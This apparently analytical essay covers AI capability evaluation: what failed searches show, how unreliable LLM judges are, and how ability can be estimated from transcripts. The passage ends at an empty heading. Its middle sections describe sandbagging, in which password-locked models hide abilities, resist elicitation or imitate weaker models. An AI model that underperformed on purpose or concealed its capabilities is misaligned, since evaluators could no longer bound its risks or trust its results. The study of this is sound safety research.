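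The size of the new test also matters. Hu and Tang found that using 64 unused questions removed the bias in a reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A retest of that size could confirm a large improvement, but not a gain of 3 points.

The harder problem is finding a grader that is different enough, because language models can share biases, as the BiasScope experiments showed. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when the judges on a jury share a tendency to reject certain good answers, the jury keeps that tendency and passes it on to the model it trains. Similarly, a jury whose members all favor confident technical prose would be no better at rejecting bad answers written that way.

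A different kind of grader gives stronger evidence. The result of running a program or checking a proof by machine doesn't depend on how convincing the text sounds, although a model can exploit loopholes in these checks too. Where no such check exists, experts can examine the winning attempt, which is practical even when reading all 200 is not. They should see the whole transcript, including the prompt, so they can tell whether the proposer supplied the answer.

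A failed rerun doesn't prove that the original success was false. If a prompt has a 1 in 50 chance of working on each try, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 reruns will all fail.

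## What a failed search for an ability shows

A whole search can fail, just as a set of reruns can. Suppose a proposer writes 2,000 prompts for a difficult chemistry task, and none of the target model's answers gets past both the judge and a second grader. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The search covered the prompts, tools and training that matter.
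2. The model tried.
3. The judge would have recognised a success.
4. The task represents the ability of concern.

If any of these four premises is false, the model may have the ability even though the search failed. Even if each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability, and the search would find it only if all four premises were true. The failure should then lower that probability to 0.34/(0.34 + 1), or about 26%. That is a substantial drop, but the model may still have the ability.

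### Lower and upper bounds

A confirmed success sets a lower bound on ability, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. The evaluator only has to show that the answer is right and that the prompt didn't supply it. It doesn't matter how thorough the search was or whether the model held back on other attempts. A failed search sets an upper bound, a limit on the most the model can do, only if all four premises are true.

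Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, and that no improvement within the current approach will change this. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Redwood's bound applies only to particular models in a particular deployment and requires assumptions that most of the essay is spent discussing.

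Statistics can provide a much narrower upper bound. If n independent attempts with the same prompt all fail, then with 95% confidence the success rate for that prompt is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is 1.5% for 200 attempts. If a judge with detection rate s passes none of the attempts, the bound rises to about 3/(ns), because the judge may have missed some successes. With s = 0.7, the success rate could be as high as 2.1%. If the judge can't recognise a correct answer at all, s is 0 and there is no bound. Even with a perfect judge, the calculation says nothing about prompts that nobody tried.

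### Coverage of the search

Those untried prompts are the obvious objection to the first premise. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have capabilities researchers don't know about. An automated search can also look thorough and still miss a lot. A proposer may stop well before its budget runs out, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the poetry experiments, or write 2,000 versions of the same idea.

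Human ideas about how to do a task can also limit the search. Redwood Research points out that models sometimes do best with methods people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, model agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. A model trained to imitate human demonstrations may perform worse than it would with its own methods.

The best reply is to make a smaller claim. Evaluators can't try every prompt, but they may not need to if they only want to know what a certain group of people could get from the model. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker. The team would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and its members would probably be more skilled. If the team fails, the terrorists will probably fail too. An automated proposer could replace the team in this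 argument only if evaluators have shown that it finds prompts at least as well as the attackers would.

No red team can match the whole machine learning research community, and someone may publish a better elicitation method soon after the evaluation. Redwood therefore suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access if a later search finds the ability. The developer can't do either after releasing the weights.

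### Whether the model tried

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to underperform on some tasks. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. They received the models and their scores on benchmarks that included science questions, programming and hacking. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

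The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Stated probability, first phase | Stated probability, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
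| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first, it gave all three honest models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and its report recommended Cedar, a sandbagging model, as the only one fit for deployment. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the 90% threshold, but most of its judgments were still in the wrong direction.

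The team's most revealing mistake was about Yew, which was functionally identical to a small model they had as a trusted reference. They found Yew's weakness suspicious because they expected the five models to be more capable than the reference.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered the hidden ability in both sandbagging models. This led the team to identify Cedar during the game. Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking test, and the team ran out of time before trying the method there. The researchers confirmed after the game that it would have worked.

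The same training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves from the demonstration. Even in a sandbagging model, the gain was a poor measure of how much the model had been hiding. Oak's score on the hacking test rose by about 35 points after fine-tuning, but by only 13 when it was given the password.

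These gains are a problem for detecting sandbagging, but much less so for an evaluator who wants an upper bound on a model's ability. The evaluator can fine-tune every model and report the score afterwards. If the training teaches an honest model something new, the bound will be too high, which is safer than one that is too low. The researchers recommend this approach for now, and it is the best reply to the objection that the model may not have tried.

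The training requires a correct demonstration of the task itself. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its performance on others, because it had been underperforming on many of them. Oak underperformed only on the hacking test, and training it on other tasks didn't help. An evaluator who trains a model on demonstrations of five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others could therefore miss sandbagging that is limited to one of the tested tasks.

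All the tasks in the game had checkable answers, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, supplied the demonstrations. The results may not carry over to open-ended work such as research, where there may be no good demonstrations and no clear standard of correctness. Reinforcement learning needs only grades, but for such work the grades would have to come from a judge, so the evidence that the model tried would depend on the judge recognising good work. Even reliable grades may not be enough, since *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that some models trained to underperform resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning.

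Another reply is that sandbagging is hard to hide. Redwood Research argues that a model that underperforms on only a few tasks will have a noticeable gap in its abilities, and that developers will constantly try to improve one that underperforms on many. But a gap is noticeable only if evaluators know what score to expect. They have a rough idea for school mathematics, but not for an unusual ability such as manipulating activations to fool a monitor. Yew's case shows that a wrong expectation can also make a model appear to be sandbagging when it isn't.

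The game can't show how often evaluators would detect sandbagging in practice, because it involved one team and a handful of models. In an easier trial game with five simpler models, the team identified one of the two sandbagging models and correctly judged all three honest ones. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, note that password-locked models may be unrealistically hard to detect because they don't have to reason about when to underperform, though their abilities may be easier to elicit than those of real sandbagging models.

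### Judges weaker than the target model

A search for an ability that the judge lacks may succeed without anyone noticing, because the judge may reject a correct answer that it can't follow. As in the AISI test with the petunia plans, checking only the accepted answers would not reveal the error.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how often judges reject correct answers to questions the judges cannot solve. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a given cell type, and computed the answer key from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, and three judges graded them with and without the key.

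| Judge | Correct answers rejected, with key | Correct answers rejected, without key | Wrong answers accepted, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 30.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.6% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |

Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected almost a third of the correct answers. Qwen3-8B rejected fewer, but only because it accepted most answers, right or wrong. Giving Claude the passages that the systems had retrieved from the scientific literature didn't help. It still rejected 33.2% of the correct answers, because a few passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices.

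Claude is much stronger than the model that wrote the answers, so its errors came from missing information, not a lack of skill. The experiment shows that even one of the strongest judges can reject many correct answers when it can't work out the solution. It doesn't show what happens when the target model is stronger than the judge.

Even with a detection rate of about 69%, a judge may miss every success in a search that produces several. When Han and colleagues had Claude regrade a sample of 300 answers without the key, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, so most of the wrongful rejections were probably not noise. If a search produces five correct answers that all use a method the judge can't follow, the judge may well reject all five. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing all five would be only 0.307⁵, or 0.3%.

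Zhou, Xu and colleagues found one reason for such rejections in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They had 15 models, up to GPT-4o, grade one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that got the problem wrong could reject a correct answer because it differed from its own. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. GPT-4 made the opposite error with the bookstore bill, when it adopted a wrong total from the answer it was grading.

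A more capable judge helped a lot on problems of medium difficulty, but little on hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models can solve many of these problems, but a search for a new ability will usually involve problems that are hard for current judges.

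When the target model was stronger, judges were slightly better at recognising its correct answers but much worse at recognising its wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, because the stronger model's mistakes were more coherent. A weak judge might therefore produce false successes more often than it misses real ones. However, the comparison of correct answers covered only problems that every model had solved at least once in 64 tries, which excludes the hardest problems.

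The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a judge doesn't have to be as capable as the target model. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this with difficult mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar gap on programming problems and grid puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time.

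These comparisons make checking look easier than it is. A model that solves 70% of the problems could accept all its own answers without reading them and still be right 70% of the time. The models did better than that by catching wrong answers, but after a failed search, we need to know whether the judge rejected right ones. The models were also checking answers from a model as strong as themselves.

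The main experiment by Elasky and colleagues used judges weaker than their targets. On the grid puzzles, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 28.8% of them, judged answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 60.5%. Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%). When the judges saw only the answer, Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers, as the objection predicts, but Gemini 3 Flash tended to accept wrong ones. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a weak judge will err in a particular direction.

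The researchers then added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that said whether it agreed with the answer and why. Compared with having the stronger model only defend its own answer, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on an average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The largest change for Opus 4.5 was that it accepted more correct answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long debate was unnecessary.

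In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A second copy of a target model suspected of sandbagging might also underperform as a critic.

Judges and human graders can also take more time than the target model did. Redwood Research notes that a person can spend a week examining something an AI agent produced in five minutes. That works for a small number of answers, but someone first has to choose which of the 2,000 to examine that closely. If the weak judge chooses, it may discard the successes before a person sees them.

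### From the test to the real ability

Evaluators often can't test a dangerous ability directly, so they use a substitute task. To find out whether a model could secretly insert vulnerabilities into a company's code, for example, they might give it artificial programming problems and estimate from the results how much damage it could do in practice.

Failure on a substitute task is weak evidence of safety if the substitute is harder than the real task. Suppose a dangerous project has three stages, and the test requires a model to complete all of them alone. A model that can do only two will fail, but it could still be dangerous to give to someone who can do the third. A test can also be harder in less obvious ways, for instance if it requires a complete written plan when an attacker would need only a few answers along the way.

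The best way to make a failed search informative is to make the test easier than the real task. If a model can't do a simple, necessary part of a project even with generous help, that is good evidence that it couldn't do the whole project. Evaluators still have to show that the part is necessary. An attacker might find a way to avoid it or get help from a person, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a model could use other models released later as tools. For instance, a model that fails a test because it can't interpret microscope images might pass a year later by sending the images to another model.

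Evaluators can repeat the test as new tools and elicitation methods appear. But they can design substitutes only for dangers they have thought of, and a failed search for one way of causing harm doesn't rule out another that nobody has tested.

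## Estimating ability from transcripts of solved tasks

Putting an upper bound on a model's ability requires tasks that the model fails, and such tasks are running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a personal post by a METR researcher, notes that GPQA was extremely hard for models in early 2024 but saturated barely a year later. A model that solves every task on a test may be just good enough for it or far better. The score can't show which, but the transcripts might. A judge can therefore be asked to estimate a model's ability from how it solved the tasks it got right.

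### When scores stop separating models

Suppose two models score 97% and 98.5% on a 200-question test. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the difference, so the scores don't show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that any model has reached.

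They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, but that count depends on how they estimated the noise. To stop the largest tests from dominating, they treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. When they used the real number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of the five saturation bands.

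Saturation can simply mean that models have mastered a task. It is a problem when the models still differ in ways the test can't detect. Two models that both solve nearly all the challenges in a beginners' hacking test may perform very differently against a real network. The usual remedy is a harder test, which takes time and money to write. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) instead keeps a saturated benchmark in use to study other qualities, such as efficiency and reliability.

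### Predicting results on harder tasks

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), published in October by a team from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tests whether transcripts of easy tasks can predict a model's performance on hard ones. The researchers ran the test retrospectively, grouping models by the half-year of their release and using each group as references for the next. The main experiments had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

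The tasks came from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and as hard otherwise. The judge saw only transcripts with correct answers, drawn from up to 100 easy tasks in each domain. Its verdicts had to predict ability as measured by results on the hard tasks.

The researchers measured this ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In their version, the probability that a model solves a task is

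P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly (0.25 with four options).

Two models with abilities of 1 and 2 would succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time on tasks with difficulty −3, discrimination a = 1 and no guessing. Separating them at the usual 95% level would take roughly 700 such tasks. If the difficulty were 1.5 instead, they would succeed 38% and 62% of the time, and about 30 tasks would be enough.

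*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different questions. The estimates can also be unstable when there are few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) split a large set of models in half and looked for the questions that best separated the models in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models when applied to the second half. Adding statistical assumptions raised this to 68%. The October study had only 48 models in its main list, 23 of them with coding results, so the abilities it tries to predict are uncertain.

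### From verdicts to an ability estimate

For pairwise judging, the judge received a task and two correct transcripts and had to say which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders. If it preferred the target model's transcript w times out of n, the researchers calculated

ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)),

and estimated the target's ability as

θ(target) = θ(reference) + ℓ/k.

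The researchers estimated the judge's sensitivity, k, from comparisons between reference models whose abilities they already knew. Suppose the judge prefers the target in 74 of 98 comparisons, so ℓ = log(75/25), or about 1.1. If k is also 1.1, the target is one unit more able than the reference. The method therefore works even if the judge is wrong quite often, provided that it prefers stronger models at a predictable rate. The final estimate combines the target's comparisons against all the reference models and is pulled slightly towards those models' average ability.

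The judge was one of the three strongest reference models, so it was often weaker than the target. This didn't seem to matter much, because the error of pairwise judging was no larger for targets further above the strongest reference. A weak judge's task is easier here than in a search for a new ability, because the answer key already determines which answers are correct.

The researchers compared pairwise judging with three other methods. In absolute scoring, the judge rated the model behind a single transcript from 1 to 10. The second method used 13 simple text features, such as length, hedging and the number of tool calls. The third used embeddings, which represent a whole transcript as a list of numbers. The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models, since all the models had perfect scores on the transcripts shown. The table gives each method's mean squared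 error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured ability.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
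| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging cut the baseline's squared error by a factor of 5.3, to 0.26. Its typical estimate was off by about 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. For a task that a model should solve half the time, an error of 0.5 units is the difference between 50% and 62%, and an error of 1.2 units is the difference between 50% and 76%. In a test that also accounted for each method's stability, the advantage of pairwise judging was statistically significant overall, but coding and cybersecurity were the only individual domains where it was significant.

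The factor of 5.3 makes the judge look better than it is, because the baseline assumes that models don't improve from one half-year to the next. Average coding ability rose by about 1.2 units from early to late 2025 and by another 1.0 by early 2026, according to the paper's overall ability estimates. Assuming a second rise of 1.2 would have given a mean squared error of about 0.14 for the eight models of early 2026, close to the judge's 0.11. In science, the same rule gives an error of about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the judge. This comparison is rough, because the overall estimates include the easy tasks, which makes the errors somewhat smaller. But it suggests that much of what the judge detected was general progress. Evaluators most need to know whether a model is unusually strong for its date, which a trend can't show, so the method should have to beat a trend and not just the previous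 half-year's average.

### Which parts of a transcript matter

The researchers then removed parts of the transcripts and repeated the comparisons on a smaller set of tasks. Hiding the models' reasoning multiplied the error of pairwise judging by about three to four, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. In science, the judge then did worse than the baseline. Reasoning made up over 90% of the text there, so little was left to compare. It made up a similar share in mathematics, but hiding it raised the error only from 0.31 to 0.51, an increase that could be due to chance.

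Hiding the tool calls and their results raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made almost no difference in coding (0.18 and 0.17). They filled about half of the transcripts in both domains, so the amount of hidden text doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the commands in a hacking challenge show how directly a model found the weakness, whereas in coding the reasoning may reveal the same things as the commands.

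The importance of reasoning is a practical difficulty, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't release their models' full reasoning. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden for every model. These tests covered only coding, however, and the results in science suggest that the method would do much worse where models use no tools.

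### Where the predictions failed

The researchers made predictions for five half-years in mathematics and five in science, going back to early 2024. Pairwise judging beat the baseline in six of the ten cases and tied with it in two. It did worse in mathematics in early 2025 (3.97 against 3.41) and early 2026 (0.57 against 0.41).

The failure in early 2025 coincided with the study's first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The error in mathematics was 0.24 for the three target models without such reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, all of which the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In a safety test, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. A model underestimated by 2.5 units would solve 92% of the tasks on which the evaluator expected it to solve half.

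The unfamiliar text explains only part of this. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts lowered the error to 3.37, still far above that for the other models. The sensitivity k came from older models, and the link between how a model writes and what it can do had changed. Schmon's *Measuring the Ruler* argues more generally that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. The text features did far worse, with an error of 578 in mathematics. That corresponds to a miss of about 24 units on a scale where all the models lay within about 6, probably because the regression extended a pattern in older transcripts to much longer ones.

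Giving the judge more transcripts doesn't reliably improve its predictions. In mathematics in early 2026, its predictions got worse as it compared more tasks, which the researchers attribute to a consistent bias that adds up instead of averaging out.

The accuracy of pairwise judging also depends on how easy tasks are defined. In the main experiments, weaker models could still fail some of the easy tasks, whereas on a fully saturated benchmark every model solves every task. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It remained low in coding (19%) and cybersecurity (40%), but reached 81% in mathematics and 118% in science. In science, then, the method did worse than the baseline on saturated tasks, which are the ones an evaluator would want it for. The method therefore works best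 for long tasks with tools, where models can take very different routes to the same result.

### Ability or style

A judge could predict ability without assessing it, by recognising how strong models tend to write. In one of the paper's examples, two models correctly gave the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, relied on a standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived it in an answer about three times as long. The judge chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2. The judge correctly picked the stronger model, but based its choice on the presence of a derivation rather than its correctness. Absolute scoring gave both transcripts a 6.

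The text features offer some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the judge only rewards length or confident wording. If it did, a formula that counts such things should do about as well, but the formula's error was more than three times as high. Length bias alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. This evidence is limited, though, because the formula had to learn the weights of 13 features from seven or eight reference models, whereas the judge had already learned from its training what a strong model's work looks like. The features also leave out some aspects of style, such as deriving a result that could simply be quoted.

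Transfer between domains is better evidence that the judge detects something general. Verdicts on coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability well, and vice versa. Verdicts from either domain predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as verdicts on those subjects' own transcripts did. The judge could be detecting general ability, but newer models are usually better at everything, so it could also be detecting a style that it associates with newer models.

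Training can change the style of a solution directly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models trained on school mathematics problems with written-out solutions. When all the training solutions contained unnecessary steps, only 40% of the model's solutions were free of them, compared with 99.9% after standard training. On the deepest problems reported, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A judge could learn something from such mistakes by checking each step, but the quantum example shows that a judge may not check.

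A better test would change either the style or the steps of a transcript while keeping the other fixed. For example, researchers could have a model rewrite a strong model's transcripts in a weak model's style, keeping the same steps, and see whether the judge's estimate falls, which would show that the estimate depends on style.

### Models that imitate weaker ones

The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are close to a worst case for this method, because they imitate both a weaker model's writing and its success rate. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 imitates one with an ability of 0. On the easy tasks that both solve, their transcripts look alike, and the judge prefers each about half the time. Then ℓ is about 0, so the estimate of the stronger model's ability is also about 0.

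The model would imitate the weaker one on the hard tasks too, so its results there wouldn't expose the mistake. The prediction would look accurate, but it would be accurate only about the ability the model shows. The October study included no model trained to hide its ability, and the auditing game had already shown how hard such models can be to identify.

Item response theory offers a partial check. A model that fails easy questions but solves hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, which a statistical test can flag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on safety benchmarks, with models instructed to behave more cautiously than usual. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on some questions. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour throughout, because the result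 can look like an ordinary model at another level of ability, as a good imitation of a weaker model would. Comparing the results with the same model's earlier ones caught 84% of these runs, but a new model has no earlier results.

Imitation can also make a weak model look strong. If a developer trains a weak model on a strong model's transcripts, it might solve easy tasks in the strong model's style. Hard tasks would reveal its weakness, because copying a style doesn't help a model solve problems beyond its ability.

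## Validating and correcting a judge

Evaluators can try to prevent a judge's errors by changing how it grades, or they can estimate the errors from a sample of human labels and correct the results. The usual ways of preventing errors require few resources, but how well they work depends on the judge and the task.

### Comparing the remedies

In April 2026, Soumik published a comparison of nine grading strategies, and the main results cover five of them. With the minimal prompt, the judge had to give a verdict and a reason. With the rubric prompt, it also had to give scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With the reasoning prompt, it had to write a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. In the swap test, the judge saw the two answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The combined strategy used the rubric, the reasoning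 and the swap.

The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label. The number before the slash is for 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and the number after it is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5% | 66.0 / 84.0% | 66.2 / 83.5% | 66.7 / 76.0% | 65.5 / 76.5% |
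| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0% | 60.0 / 74.0% | 65.2 / 87.0% | 58.8 / 70.0% | 69.5 / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4% | 64.0 / 71.9% | 65.4 / 76.4% | 66.5 / 62.3% | 65.7 / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5% | 67.2 / 58.5% | 66.0 / 70.5% | 68.0 / 60.0% | 69.5 / 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0% | 65.5 / 82.0% | 65.5 / 83.0% | 68.2 / 78.5% | 71.0 / 81.0% |
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

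On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5, but made almost no difference to Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. The rubric alone had little effect, but its five criteria were generic, so this is weak evidence about how a detailed rubric written for one task would perform.

Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, but only because of how the test scores ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. If a judge contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs, a single call would get about 10 of those right by luck, but counting contradictions as ties gets none right. An evaluator who sends those 20 pairs to a person avoids this loss and learns which verdicts are unreliable. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties, so some of the judges' ties counted as correct.

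The choice of judge affected the price more than the choice of strategy did. With the combined strategy, 10,000 verdicts would cost about $10 from Gemini Flash and $150 from Claude, although Flash agreed with people slightly more often.

The strongest bias Soumik measured was a preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.68 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini Pro chose it 97%. The human sample is very small and includes Soumik, but the gap is large.

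Having the judge reason before giving a verdict reduced the preference to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the answers. This should work better if the judge isn't supposed to grade formatting.

Soumik also suggests telling judges to ignore formatting, but none of the nine strategies tested included such a warning. When Zhou and colleagues gave their judges a similar warning, to disregard the language of the answers, most still preferred English answers to English questions. They didn't run the experiment without the warning, so it may still have helped a little.

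The evidence for reference answers is much stronger, though evaluators often don't have them. In the solar cell experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers without an answer key and 2.3% with one.

A panel of different models can help without a key, as ten judges did in the experiments on consensus debiasing, but only if the models make different mistakes. If three judges each pass 5% of failed attempts independently, a majority of them will pass only 0.7%. But if all three pass the same 2% of failed attempts, the panel will pass at least that 2%.

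### Correcting the pass rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can also correct its results. Solving the formula for the observed success rate for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f),

where q is the observed success rate, s the detection rate and f the false success rate. With q = 5.85%, s = 90% and f = 5%, this returns 0.85/85, or 1%. If f is really 6%, the result is −0.15/84, or about −0.2%, which is impossible. One percentage point of error in f is enough to make the whole ability disappear.

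Measuring f that precisely takes a lot of human labels. Suppose people label 400 failed attempts, of which the judge passed 5%. The 95% margin of error on f is then about 2.1 percentage points, so p could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%. To reduce the margin to half a point, people would have to label about 7,300 failures, and p could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

The detection rate is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 attempts contains only about 10 successes if p is 1%. It also matters less, since the corrected rate would rise only from 1% to 1.3% if s were 70% instead of 90%.

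Both rates also have to be measured on the same kind of answers the judge is scoring, because f can be much higher for answers found by a search than for ordinary ones. Suppose a model lacks an ability, and the search finds a prompt whose failed answers the judge passes 20% of the time. An evaluator who corrects this using the f of 5% measured on ordinary answers gets an estimated success rate of 15/85, or about 18%, when the true rate is zero. People therefore have to label answers from the search, and do so again if the search continues.

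When real successes are rare, it is usually more efficient to label everything the judge accepted and only a sample of what it rejected. Suppose a search makes 2,000 attempts and the judge passes 117 of them (5.85%). People label all 117 and find 18 real successes. They also label a random sample of 400 of the 1,883 rejected attempts and find none. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.75% of the rejected attempts, or 14, are successes. The search therefore produced between 18 and 32 successes, a rate of 0.9% to 1.6%.

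This takes only 517 labels and doesn't require separate estimates of s and f. It still depends on people recognising a success.

### How many labels a judge can save

Another approach is to have people label a random sample of answers while the judge grades all of them. The evaluator then adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample. With the best possible weighting and unlimited verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If ρ is 0.5, for example, the evaluator needs a quarter fewer labels.

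In 2025, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit to these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the target model, no such method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. Accuracy here means the share of the judge's verdicts, or of the target's answers, that are right.

The reason is easiest to see when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the target answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 90 of the judge's 100 verdicts are right. In the best case for saving labels, the judge's ten mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. It then rejects twenty answers, ten wrong and ten correct, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

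More generally, a judge that is no more accurate than the target must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. As long as its verdicts are positively correlated with the truth, this means that

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2p),

where p is the target's accuracy. The limit is 44% for p = 90% and approaches 50% as p approaches 100%. A typical weak judge will save less, because it will also accept some wrong answers.

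The theorem applies mainly to models that get most answers right. It requires that the judge be no more accurate than the target, which is rarely true if the target succeeds on only 1% of attempts, because a judge that rejects everything is then 99% accurate. But even without that limit, a judge saves few labels when the ability is rare. One that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would save 72% of the labels if half the answers were right, but only 13% if 1% were.

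The limit also assumes that people label a random sample. The 517 labels in the example are so informative because people labelled every accepted answer instead.

### Skewed Score

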